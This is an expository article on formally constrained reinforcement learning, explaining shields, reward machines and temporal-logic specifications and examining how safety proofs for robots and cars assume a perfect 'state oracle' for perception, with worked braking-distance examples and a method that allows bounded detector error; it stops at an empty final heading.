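# Formally constrained reinforcement learning and the assumption of a symbolic state oracle

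## Reinforcement learning, formal constraints and symbolic states

Formally constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error while a specification (a rule written in logic) either restricts the agent's actions or defines its rewards. The agent might be a robot, a drone or a program that plays a video game. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses the name for the problem of providing formal guarantees in reinforcement learning. Trial and error can find good behaviour that nobody knows how to program by hand, but it lacks guarantees, which logic can supply. A rule such as "never hit the obstacle" is hard to apply, however, because it refers to obstacles and distances, while a robot's camera produces pixels.

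### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for moving from s to s′ after action a, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a grid of cells, some of which hold buildings. Each cell is a state, and the actions are north, east, south and west. If the drone chooses north in cell 4A, it arrives in 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it into 5B, where there is a building. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the drone reached 4A.

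A policy π(a | s) assigns a probability to each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy that maximises the expected return

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which later rewards count for less. A calculation in the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how gentle the discount can be: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84.

At the start, the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step, the agent moves that estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the estimates are stored in a table, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every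 action in every state indefinitely, including actions that crash it into a building.

A table works for a grid of a hundred cells but not for camera images, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256^10,000 possible values. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the image as input and outputs a value or a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights in the same trial-and-error loop. The network receives a raw observation, meaning the sensor output, with no description of what the image contains. It learns to respond to patterns in the pixels that help predict reward.

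### Hidden states and beliefs

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the world has a state w that the agent does not see, and the agent instead receives an observation o with probability p(o | w). In the survey's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, and each may require a different action.

The principled response is to keep a belief: a probability distribution over the states the world might be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

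b′(w′) ∝ p(o | w′) · Σ p(w′ | w, a) b(w),

where the sum runs over the old states w. The sum predicts where the world has gone, and the factor in front corrects the prediction in the light of what the sensors delivered. Suppose a robot facing a door gives equal odds to the north and the south corridor. It stays in its corridor, looks again and sees a window, which a look shows 90% of the time in the north corridor and 30% of the time in the south. Its belief in "north" rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

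A belief contains all the information from the past that the agent needs to choose well. But the agent needs correct models of the world and of its own sensors to compute a belief, and *Reinforcement Learning* describes the exact calculation as "wildly intractable" even with those models.

### What a penalty can and cannot do

The obvious way to train the drone never to touch a building is to penalise it for touching one. In the notation of *FAITH* (2026), a study of safety filters for learning agents, the agent maximises r(s, a) − β[h(s)]₊, where h(s) measures how badly the state violates the constraint, the bracket is zero when there is no violation, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

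An agent that learns from this signal has to hit buildings to learn that it should avoid them. Hunt and colleagues write that learning a policy this way can involve millions of unsafe actions. This uses computing time in a simulator, but it would be unacceptable on a street. Könighofer and colleagues point out that safety is not guaranteed even after training, because an agent acting to the best of its knowledge may still choose an unsafe action.

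The reward for unsafe behavior can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose a robot gains 2 units of reward by cutting a corner, with a 1% risk of a collision that carries a penalty of 100. The expected penalty is only 1, so cutting the corner is the optimal policy, and an agent that learns it has learned correctly. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would make this shortcut suboptimal, but choosing the right penalty requires someone to know the odds of a collision and decide how bad it would be. Hunt and colleagues give a more uncomfortable example, in which a designer must decide how much battery efficiency a pedestrian's life is worth.

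Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue generally against using fixed penalties for requirements that must be met. A penalty weight sets the rate at which performance is traded against compliance, but it doesn't set the level of compliance. They illustrate this with a small problem: minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is x = arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x, and for every weight c its minimum is at an end of the interval. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which violates the constraint. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than required and gives the worst possible performance. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight produces the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that start from the constraint, such as adjusting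 the weight during training. This helps find the right trade-off, but according to *FAITH*, safety and performance in reinforcement learning still compete inside the same optimisation.

Experiments show both failures on a small scale. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) trained an agent on a grid where slippery tiles lie next to lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for entering lava, and the chance of a slip was 0.1. Averaged over five runs, the agent earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) tried a large penalty in a grid world with bombs and walls, and that agent never reached the reward that the others did. Both are toy worlds, and a better-tuned penalty might have done better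 in either, but a designer would like to avoid such tuning when the requirement is that something must never happen.

### Rules in temporal logic, and shields

A formal specification states the requirement directly. It is built from propositions, which are statements such as "the robot touches an obstacle" or "the robot is at the office" that are true or false at each time step. Each run of the system produces a trace, which lists in order the propositions that are true at each step. The specification defines which traces are allowed.

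Linear temporal logic is the usual language for this. It adds to "and", "or" and "not" a few operators about time: X (at the next step), G (at every step from now on), F (at some step from now on) and U (one thing holds until another does). "Never hit the obstacle" becomes

G ¬hit.

The errand "fetch coffee, then go to the office" becomes

F(coffee ∧ X F office),

or in words: at some point the agent gets coffee, and at some point after that it is at the office. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (2021) uses this formula and shows how it shrinks as the work gets done. Once the agent has the coffee, what remains is F office.

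The first formula is a safety property, meaning that a finite stretch of the trace can prove a violation, because there is a step at which the robot hit something. The second is a liveness property. No finite stretch can prove that it has failed, since the coffee may always arrive later. The distinction matters in reinforcement learning because a specification can restrict actions, which suits safety properties, or define reward, which suits tasks such as delivering coffee.

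A shield checks each of the agent's actions against the specification and blocks or replaces unsafe ones, both during and after training. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

Engineers build a shield from the specification and a model of how the environment may respond to each action. An algorithm marks the states that violate the specification, then works backwards, adding every state from which the environment could force a violation whatever the agent does, until none remain. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent outside the marked set. In the drone example, cell 4A contains no building, but the wind can turn both a move north and a move east into a crash in 5B. The algorithm therefore marks 4A too, and the shield has to stop the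 drone before it gets there.

Alshiekh and colleagues apply this to a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and each valve setting must be held for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres and the tank might fill up before the valve could be closed. At 94 litres the level is still safe, so a penalty for overflowing would come only after the mistake of opening the valve.

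Requiring a guarantee against every possible response of the environment can leave the agent with no permitted actions. Many shields therefore permit any action whose computed risk stays under a threshold. On the lava grid, Pranger and Könighofer set thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and the shielded agents earned high reward early with few violations.

The model behind a shield can include only the safety-relevant features, those that decide whether an action is safe. To keep a drone away from buildings, it needs position and wind, but can ignore temperature and the address on the parcel. The proof then covers only the model. A shield can ensure that the drone never enters a state marked "collision", as Könighofer and colleagues put it, but not that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

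### The coffee errand as a reward machine

For errands, researchers often turn the specification into a reward machine, a finite automaton that moves from state to state as propositions come true and pays out reward on the way. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, start from the remark that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, so its structure might as well be open to the agent, which can then learn faster. The coffee errand needs three states:

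| Machine state | What is true now | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | at the coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | anything else | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Has coffee | at the office | Finished | 1 |
| Has coffee | anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

The first two states match the two stages of the formula, before and after it shrinks to F office. This is expected because, as *Skill Machines* (2022) notes, large fragments of temporal logic translate into reward machines that give a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

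*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) traces one run through a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, then goes down twice to the office at (4, 4) and earns a reward of 1. If it instead went straight down from the same start, it would make the same last move into the same cell but earn nothing. Because the reward depends on history, no function of the agent's position can compute it, and a method that assumes a Markov reward cannot distinguish the two arrivals.

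The machine fixes this by serving as a memory. If the agent's state is the pair of its cell and the machine's current state, the reward is Markov again, and ordinary algorithms such as Q-learning apply. This only increases the number of states from 108 cells to 216 pairs while the errand lasts. However, a finite automaton cannot keep an unbounded count, so it cannot represent a reward that depends on how many times the agent has ever visited a cell.

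Toro Icarte and colleagues' own version of the task adds decorations, and stepping on one ends the episode without reward. This states a safety rule through reward, so the agent learns to avoid the decorations after it has broken some. A shield with the same rule would have kept the agent off them from the first step.

The machine needs the set of true propositions at every step in order to move. The labelling function returns this set, given the state before a move, the action and the state after it. On the grid, the function is a lookup table in which cell (3, 6) maps to coffee.

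### One image, two descriptions

Put the same robot in a real corridor, with a camera that takes colour images of 640 by 480 pixels. One image is a list of 921,600 numbers. To apply the two rules at that moment, a shield and a reward machine would need something like this:

| Rule | Quantity | Value at this moment |
|---|---|---|
| Never hit the obstacle | distance to the nearest obstacle | 1.4 metres |
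| Never hit the obstacle | speed of the robot | 0.8 metres per second |
| Fetch coffee, then go to the office | at the coffee machine | false |
| Fetch coffee, then go to the office | at the office | false |

The right-hand column is a symbolic state, a short list of named quantities and true-or-false statements in the vocabulary of the specification. The image is the raw observation. None of the four entries is a pixel or a simple function of a few pixels. A single still image does not show the speed, and the office door may look like every other door on the corridor. Most of the 921,600 numbers in the image record carpet, paint and daylight, and neither rule depends on those.

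A perception map is a function that converts the image to the list, and it may be wrong. In grid worlds it is nearly trivial. Pranger and Könighofer's software requires the user to supply a short Python function for this, which just copies the agent's coordinates when the observation already contains them. A camera image doesn't contain coordinates, so the function has to infer them.

Alshiekh and colleagues encountered this gap in one of their experiments, on the Atari game *Seaquest*. The player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, and their specification also forbade surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The learning agent received only colour images of the screen, but the shield required the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers, which the experimenters computed from the internal state of the game simulator.

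## What the state oracle is and why most methods assume one

In the *Seaquest* experiment, the shield could get the submarine's depth from the program that draws the screen, but a car on a street has no such program. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a car approaching a stop sign. (A cyber-physical system is a machine whose software controls physical motion.) The proof that the car never passes the sign refers to the car's position x, its speed v and the sign's position m. The car's sensors do not provide m, so the car has to work out where to stop from a camera image that contains a red octagon.

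### A perception map that is never wrong

Most methods in formally constrained reinforcement learning skip this step by assuming a state oracle, a perception map that is always right. To put this exactly, let w be the true state of the world, o an observation that the sensors may deliver in w, and σ(w) the true values of the variables or propositions in the specification. A perception map ψ is a state oracle if

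ψ(o) = σ(w)

for every state w and every observation o that can occur in it. In the car's case, the map must return the place where the sign really stands, whatever the light, the weather or the angle.

No function of the image can satisfy this condition if two streets can produce the same image with the sign at different distances, because one output cannot equal two different values. Experimenters avoid this problem by computing σ(w) from the simulator's record of w instead of from the image. IBM's patent *Formally safe symbolic reinforcement learning on visual inputs* defines an oracle as a theoretical function that "always returns the correct answer" but that nobody knows how to build, and adds that real-world systems have none. Hunt and colleagues, who built the first method that works without an oracle, wrote in 2020 that all existing methods relied on one.

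### Where each method uses the symbolic state

Fulton and colleagues write their stop-sign proof in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems in which software makes decisions at intervals and physics runs in between. The car may always brake, with deceleration b. It may accelerate, at rate A, only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

where ε is the longest time before the car can choose again. The right-hand side covers the worst case, in which the car accelerates for the whole interval and only then brakes. Take a car at 10 metres per second with A = 2, b = 5 and ε = 0.5. In half a second of acceleration it covers 5.25 metres and reaches 11 metres per second, and braking from that speed takes another 12.1 metres. The formula therefore permits acceleration only if the sign is at least 17.35 metres away.

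Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, build a learning algorithm around such tests. A theorem prover checks the safety proof, and a procedure called ModelPlex derives from it a monitor CM(a, s), which is true only if the proof allows action a in state s. The sixth line of their learning loop is

u := choose({a ∈ A | CM(a, curr)}).

Here A is the set of actions, and the agent picks its next action u from those that pass the monitor in the current state, curr. A state in this algorithm is a list that gives every variable a number, and the environment provides the complete list. If a detector supplies m instead, and places the sign at 20 metres when it stands at 15, the monitor permits acceleration. The car can then stop 2.35 metres past the sign, even though every line of the proof is still correct.

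A shield built from an automaton uses the symbolic state just before each action. Alshiekh and colleagues give the shield an observer function f, which turns the state s into a label f(s). The shield then permits the actions λ(q, f(s)), where q is its memory of what has happened so far. In one of their experiments, a car learns to drive clockwise around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel arena. The label records which side of the car has a wall within 60 pixels, and they compute it from the car's exact coordinates and heading. Their correctness theorem guarantees that the sequence of labels and actions satisfies the specification. If f labeled a side clear when there was a wall, the sequence could still satisfy the specification while the car hit the wall.

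Methods that define reward through temporal logic need the symbolic state a moment later, after the agent has acted. Hasanbeig and colleagues translate the formula into a type of Büchi automaton, as Fulton and Platzer report in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018). A Büchi automaton reads the true propositions at each step and accepts an endless run if the run keeps bringing it back to certain accepting states, which suits a task such as visiting the office again and again. When the agent reaches a new state s′, the automaton moves from q to

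q′ = δ(q, L(s′)),

where L is the labelling function, and the agent earns reward if q′ is an accepting state. Hahn and colleagues (2019) use a similar construction for a wider class of objectives. The reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues make the corresponding move from u to δ(u, L(s, a, s′)). A wrong label in these methods does not let a dangerous action through. It pays the agent for something that did not happen, or fails to pay it for something that did. Hunt and colleagues count the methods of both Hasanbeig and Hahn among those that assume a noiseless symbolic state.

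De Giacomo and colleagues (2019) instead use separate features of the world for the rule and the learner. They call their method a restraining bolt, after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The bolt's designer writes the rule in terms of the bolt's features, which the learner never observes. The learner receives only the current state of the bolt's automaton and the reward that comes with it, in addition to its own features. Suppose the coffee robot senses only its own position, while the bolt has a sensor for whether the cup is full. The robot can then learn to obey a rule about full cups without any representation of fullness. This is useful when an authority sets the rule and a separate company builds the robot. But the cup sensor still has to be right, so the rule still depends on an oracle even though the learner doesn't need one.

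### Proofs over a dozen variables

The most practical reason for the assumption is that proofs are difficult to construct. According to Fulton and colleagues, a model of a car or a quadcopter might have 10 to 15 differential equations, which refer directly to positions and speeds. Even at this size, engineers have to combine manual steps with automatic search, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula of this kind is true. They can construct proofs about a quantity such as braking distance, but nobody has equations for how individual pixels change when a car brakes.

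The limit for shields is the number of states. Alshiekh and colleagues built their water-tank shield from a game with 602 states, which a computer solves in less than a second. Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that their 2026 software works only for small state spaces because it lists every state explicitly, and even a small greyscale image has more possible values than any computer could list.

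Some verification tools can handle high-dimensional problems. Fulton and colleagues mention analyses of very large systems, but these require affine dynamics (each rate of change is a linear function plus a constant) and work only for certain types of specification. Tools for verifying image-recognition networks also scale to large inputs, but they check one image at a time, while a safety proof has to cover how a situation changes over time.

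Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, came closest to including a neural network in the safety proof. They wanted a shield that improves as the agent learns, which requires a new proof after every round of learning. Verifying a neural network that often is computationally infeasible, so they paired the network with a simpler policy that divides the state space into regions and applies a linear rule in each. Before every action, a monitor checks that the network's choice can lead only to states in a set that has been proved safe. If the check fails, the simpler policy acts instead. After each round, the algorithm fits a new simple policy to the network's behaviour and proves it safe. The network can be arbitrarily complex, but the regions, the linear rules and the safe set are all defined over a short vector of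 state variables.

These are good reasons to use a symbolic state, but much weaker reasons to assume that it is read without error, since a proof over 15 variables can allow a margin of error in each without adding more variables. Engineers already do this for other sources of error. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer model a car whose acceleration is subject to an unpredictable but bounded disturbance. They insist that the proof cover every possible disturbance, because even one that occurs only 5% of the time may occur on a long drive. Yet the monitor they derive from this model treats the positions of the car and the obstacle as exact. By their own standard, it should also cover every misreading that a detector might produce.

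### What a pedestrian is, in pixels

If someone could prove that a detector is always right, methods would not have to assume it, but the proof needs a specification of what the detector should do. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) ask how to specify a module that distinguishes humans from other objects, and suspect that writing such a specification may be impossible.

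*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a logical formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, a torso, arms and a head. The formula may well be accurate, but nobody can specify those parts in pixels any more than they can specify a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (2019) adds that the inputs themselves are hard to describe, because any array of numbers from 0 to 255 is technically an image, few such arrays make sense, and nobody can say which. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that in most cases there is still no precise mathematical definition of the realistic inputs. The common substitute is a small region around each training example, but a data set can hold hundreds of millions of examples, too many for engineers to write the regions directly into a specification.

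The detector is right when ψ(o) = σ(w), and a person with a tape measure can check this for a particular stop sign. The difficulty is only that we have no way to express the same condition in terms of o alone. A verification tool works on the network and its input, and neither contains w.

One response is to put w back by including a simulator in the proof. *CAMUS* takes the parameters of a simulated scene, such as where a pedestrian stands, and treats the image as the simulator's output for those parameters. The proof must then show that the network responds correctly to every scene the simulator can draw. This gives "pedestrian" a formal definition, but the definition covers only what this simulator draws as a pedestrian. *Generate and Verify* (2020), which calls a formal specification of correct pedestrian classification impossible, makes a similar compromise. It verifies a network over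 a region of meaningful configurations, using models that make the analysis partly statistical.

Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers specify the whole vehicle, for example by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object, and leave the recognition module without its own specification. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, takes this approach by running the complete system in simulation and checking whether the vehicle meets its requirement. This is sensible for testing, because the true distance is available in simulation. It doesn't help a shield on a street, which must check an action before the car takes it and has only perception's estimate of the distance. Seshia and colleagues point out that the vehicle needs a set of sensors to check the minimum-distance rule.

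The difficulty of defining a pedestrian explains why nobody has proved that a detector is an oracle, but it gives no reason to think that one is. A team without a definition can still test a detector on ten thousand labelled photographs and count its mistakes.

### Simulators and the MiniGrid tool

In a simulator, the oracle exists because the program stores every object's position in memory, where a line of code can read it.

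The shielding software of Pranger and Könighofer is a current example. Its core, TempestPy, computes shields from a model of the environment and connects them to standard learning programs. For most environments, the user has to write both the model and the perception map, here called τ, which must also sort continuous values into categories if the model is coarser than the environment. For small grid worlds, the companion library MiniGridSafe generates the model from the environment's own definition with a single command. The model then matches the environment by construction, so the user doesn't have to write the model or τ.

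They test this in a grid where the agent must reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 if it is caught, and loses 0.01 for each step. They model the adversary's behavior as worst-case, and the shield permits no risk. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and avoided the adversary. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the adversary, and the number of times it was caught rose steadily throughout training.

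This is good evidence that a shield helps an agent learn when the symbolic state is available, but the experiment involves no perception and so provides no evidence about it. Pranger and Könighofer name two barriers to the ordinary use of shields: convenient software is lacking, and modelling takes effort. In a grid world, those probably are the main barriers. They plan to generate models automatically for other libraries, including Isaac Lab for robotics, but Isaac Lab is also a simulator that stores the positions of its robots.

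Theoretical work starts from the same assumption. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields that must keep the probability of reaching a bad state below a limit. It proves that no such shield can also leave every safe policy unchanged, because two risky choices in different branches of the future may each be acceptable alone but not together, and a shield has information only about the branch it is in. The paper's shields take the history of states and choices as input, and it describes the resulting safety as holding "within the assumed model". It leaves hidden states to a separate literature. This is reasonable for a mathematical paper, but it also means that a decade of progress on shields has done little to test the assumption of a state oracle.

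### Perception and control as separate modules

Engineers also have a principled reason to keep perception out of the proof. Fulton and Platzer describe the planning and control software of a self-driving car as a stack of layers. From top to bottom, these are a route planner, a layer that chooses manoeuvres such as changing lanes, a motion planner that works out each manoeuvre, and a controller that operates the engine and brakes. They first prove the controller safe, then extend the proof upwards layer by layer, leaving perception outside it. A team can then retrain the learned policy without changing the proof. Fulton and colleagues argue that if the team instead relied on driving statistics for the whole car, even a slight modification would mean certifying the car again from the beginning.

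A proof about the controller can assume that the position is correct, just as a proof about a sorting program can assume that the list is finite, but someone then has to show that the assumption holds. This is trivial for the list. A perception module can guarantee at most that its position estimate is within some distance of the truth, or that the estimate is right in a certain proportion of cases, and neither guarantee is enough for the stop-sign proof. Separating perception from control is still sound engineering, but the proof about the controller must assume only what perception can guarantee. Fulton and Platzer call a combined guarantee for perception and control an "obvious next step", and in the same passage describe specifying correct perception as an open problem.

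### Observability, dynamics and the specification

The state oracle is easy to confuse with other assumptions, because the failure of any of them can end in the same accident. Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions behind the verification of cyber-physical systems:

1. The symbolic state of the world is known in advance.
2. The designer knows which actions the vehicle, and every other agent nearby, might take in each state.
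3. The designer's model of motion is accurate enough to predict what those actions do to quantities such as position and speed.

Item 1 is a slightly weaker form of the state oracle, because it allows positions to be known only to within an error bound. Items 2 and 3 together amount to a correct model of the dynamics. The list omits full observability and a correct specification, although many methods assume both and the guarantee for the car also depends on the specification.

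| Assumption | What it means for the car | How it can fail while the others hold |
|---|---|---|
| State oracle | The m in the monitor is where the sign stands | The detector places a clearly visible sign 5 metres too far away |
| Full observability | The sensors reveal everything that affects what happens next | The driver behind is about to overtake and has not signalled |
| Correct dynamics | The brakes deliver the deceleration b | The road is wet |
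| Correct specification | Staying behind m is what safety requires | A pedestrian crosses the road before the sign |

Full observability depends on what the sensor data contain, whereas having an oracle depends on whether the perception map extracts the specification's variables from them correctly. A detector can misplace a sign that is in plain view, so a state can be observable without an oracle. The perception map can also get every variable in the specification right while something outside the specification, such as another driver's intentions, stays hidden. Both assumptions fail when a parked lorry hides the sign, because the image no longer determines m and so no function of the image can be an oracle. Fulton and Platzer (2018) make both assumptions at once when they assume that the agent "can directly observe the entire state", because their state already consists of named numerical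 variables.

Whether a specification is correct does not depend on perception. The stop-sign formula guarantees only that x ≤ m. Even with perfect perception, a car that stops a kilometre early satisfies it, and so does one that runs over a pedestrian ten metres before the sign.

Researchers have relaxed the assumption about the dynamics but kept the oracle. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) does not require a single correct model. The agent starts with several models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe according to all of them. It discards any model that the observed motion contradicts. This preserves safety as long as one of the models is accurate. However, the observed motion is still a sequence of states in which every variable has an exact value.

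In operation, the 2018 algorithm cannot distinguish a wrong sensor reading from a wrong model. Its second monitor compares successive states with the predicted motion. In the simplest example, a car that starts at position p with speed v and accelerates at rate A for t seconds must end up at exactly p + vt + At²/2. At 10 metres per second with A = 2, the car should advance 1.01 metres in a tenth of a second. If a sensor reports 1.05 metres, the monitor returns false. The algorithm treats this as a failure of the model, where its safety proof no longer applies, and lets the agent choose any action, including unsafe ones.

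The 2019 algorithm would respond to the same reading by permanently discarding the accurate model. If it discarded every model this way, it would count every action as safe, because no model would remain to rule any action out. The shields of Alshiekh and colleagues have a similar problem. When the labels contradict the model of the environment, the construction counts the safety game as won, because the shield only has to work where the model is right, and it permits every action from then on. These choices are defensible with a state oracle, because a surprise can only mean that the physics differs from the model. But if the labels come from a real sensor, a single bad reading can switch off the protection even when the model is accurate.

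## A safety proof that allows for bounded perception error

A safety proof for a car can tolerate perception errors if the braking rule leaves room for them. Hunt and colleagues used this principle in their method, Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning. They replaced the state oracle with an object detector and assumed that it misplaces objects by at most a known distance ε. (The stop-sign rule used ε for the time between decisions, which is T here.) The revised version they published in 2021 differs on some important points from the one they posted in 2020.

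### The detector, the monitor and the policy

The detector ψ is a neural network that turns a camera image into a list of the positions of the safety-relevant objects. Hunt and colleagues generate its training images from one picture of each object and one of the background. A program flips and rotates the objects and pastes them onto the background at random places, so the correct positions are known without anyone labelling them. The network divides an image into squares of 4 by 4 pixels. For each square and each kind of object, it estimates the probability that such an object has its centre there. A square counts as a detection if this probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring square has a higher one.

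The monitor φ(o, a) works like Fulton and Platzer's CM(a, s), but it takes the detector's list of positions o as input instead of the true state. Hunt and colleagues derive it from a safety proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X. IBM's patent covers a predecessor whose rules were not backed by proofs.

When the agent proposes an action a after seeing an image s, a guard computes φ(ψ(s), a). If the result is false, the guard picks a substitute uniformly at random from the actions that pass. Hunt and colleagues considered always using the same substitute, but then the agent could not distinguish the unsafe action from its replacement and would have no reason to stop proposing it. A random substitute makes the outcome more variable, and they expect the agent to learn to avoid that variability. In the forerunner, Fulton and colleagues tried penalising the agent for proposing unsafe actions and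 found that this lowered overall performance without guiding the agent away from unsafe states.

The policy is a separate neural network that receives the whole image. Hunt and colleagues train it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update. Because the policy doesn't depend on the detector's list, it can learn to collect objects that have no detector, and only the objects in the safety rule need one.

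### A braking rule with a margin for error

Hunt and colleagues illustrate the margin with a vehicle that must not hit a fixed obstacle. Their printed formula gives the gap as x − o, the vehicle's position minus the obstacle's, which would put the obstacle behind the vehicle because the vehicle moves towards larger x. It is easier to derive the rule again, with d as the detector's reported distance to the obstacle ahead.

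As in the stop-sign rule, the worst case is that the car accelerates at rate A for the whole interval T and then brakes at rate B. The two stretches measure vT + AT²/2 and (v + AT)²/2B. The true distance may be as short as d − ε, so together they must be shorter than that. Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives

2B(d − ε) > v² + (A + B)(AT² + 2Tv).

The car from the stop-sign example, with B = 5, A = 2, T = 0.5 and v = 10, needs 17.35 metres. With ε = 1, it may accelerate only if the detector reports more than 18.35 metres.

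Suppose the detector reports 18.5 metres. If the obstacle is really 17.5 metres away, the error is within the bound and the car can stop with 15 centimetres to spare. If the detector overestimates the distance by 3 metres, the obstacle is 15.5 metres away and the car overruns it by 1.85 metres. Setting ε to 3 would have prevented this, but the car would then need a reported distance of more than 20.35 metres even when the detector is right.

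The ε in this rule is the error in a distance, whereas a detector's error bound usually applies to each position. If the detector locates both the car and the obstacle in the image, and each position may be off by 1 metre, the distance between them may be off by 2 metres. Hunt and colleagues allow for this in their example by limiting the perception error to ε/2.

### Four assumptions and a loop invariant

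The general method rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector's position for every safety-relevant object is within ε of the true position.
2. The agent starts in a safe state, and every state it can reach through safe actions offers at least one more safe action.
3. The model of the dynamics covers everything that can happen. It may also allow for changes that never occur.
4. The model of the agent's own control choices is complete in the same sense.

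Theorem 1 in the 2020 preprint states that if these assumptions hold along a run and the guard checks every action, then safe(ψ(s)) is true for every image s in the run. Here "safe" is the safety condition from the specification, such as "the distance to the obstacle exceeds ε".

The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and survives every round of choosing an action and letting the world move. In the braking example, the invariant J is that the car can still stop:

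2B(d − ε) > v².

KeYmaera X proves that J holds in every permitted starting state of the model. It also proves that J implies safety, because v² is never negative and so d must exceed ε. Finally, it proves that every permitted action preserves J, the requirement from which the braking rule was derived.

The rest is induction over the images:

1. The positions extracted from the first image satisfy the starting conditions, so they satisfy J.
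2. Suppose the positions extracted from some image satisfy J. The guard lets through only an action that the monitor permits, and by assumption the model covers the change from these positions to the next extracted ones. The next positions therefore satisfy J too.
3. J holds for every image, and since J implies safety, so does the safety condition.

### From the extracted distance to the true one

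Theorem 1 concerns ψ(s), the positions that the detector extracts, but a collision depends on the true positions. Under the first assumption, the extracted distance is wrong by at most ε, so if it exceeds ε, the true distance is greater than zero. The specification must include this margin, because requiring only a positive extracted distance would permit a collision.

The second step of the induction poses a further difficulty because it requires the extracted positions to move as the model predicts, and a detector can violate this requirement while staying within ε. Suppose the detector reports 18.4 metres when the true distance is 17.4, and the monitor permits acceleration. Half a second later, the car has covered 5.25 metres and is travelling at 11 metres per second, with 12.15 metres left. It needs 12.1 metres to stop, so it is still safe. But if the next reading is a metre too low,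 at 11.15, the extracted distance has shrunk by 7.25 metres, which is more than the model allows. Worse, the printed rule applies the same kind of test to braking, which requires 2B(d − ε) > v². Here the left side is 101.5 and the right side is 121, so the guard rejects even braking and leaves no action available.

Both detector errors were within the bound, so the first assumption held, but the second and third failed for the extracted positions. The theorem Hunt and colleagues published doesn't mention ε. It requires only that the extracted starting positions are safe and that the model and the detector together are correct. These conditions make the proof valid, but the second excludes much of the ordinary noise that ε was meant to cover, unless the model also allows for jumps in the readings.

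For the braking rule, a proof about the true distance D avoids the problem. The invariant is 2BD > v², and the monitor always permits braking. Braking preserves the invariant because each metre travelled lowers both 2BD and v² by 2B. Acceleration requires the monitor's approval, which is based on the reported distance d. Since D is at least d − ε, approval guarantees that the car can stop after accelerating for the full interval. The proof requires every reading to be within ε of D, but successive readings don't have to agree with each other.

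Mitsch and Platzer develop a general approach of this kind in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018). They include sensor uncertainty in the model and derive monitors that read measurements but come with proofs about the true values. If a control choice fails the monitor, a fallback controller overrides it before it takes effect. This work predates Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning, so the gap between extracted and true positions is not a fundamental obstacle. However, the proof has to include the sensor, and someone has to supply a bound on its error.

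### Missed objects and unknown speeds

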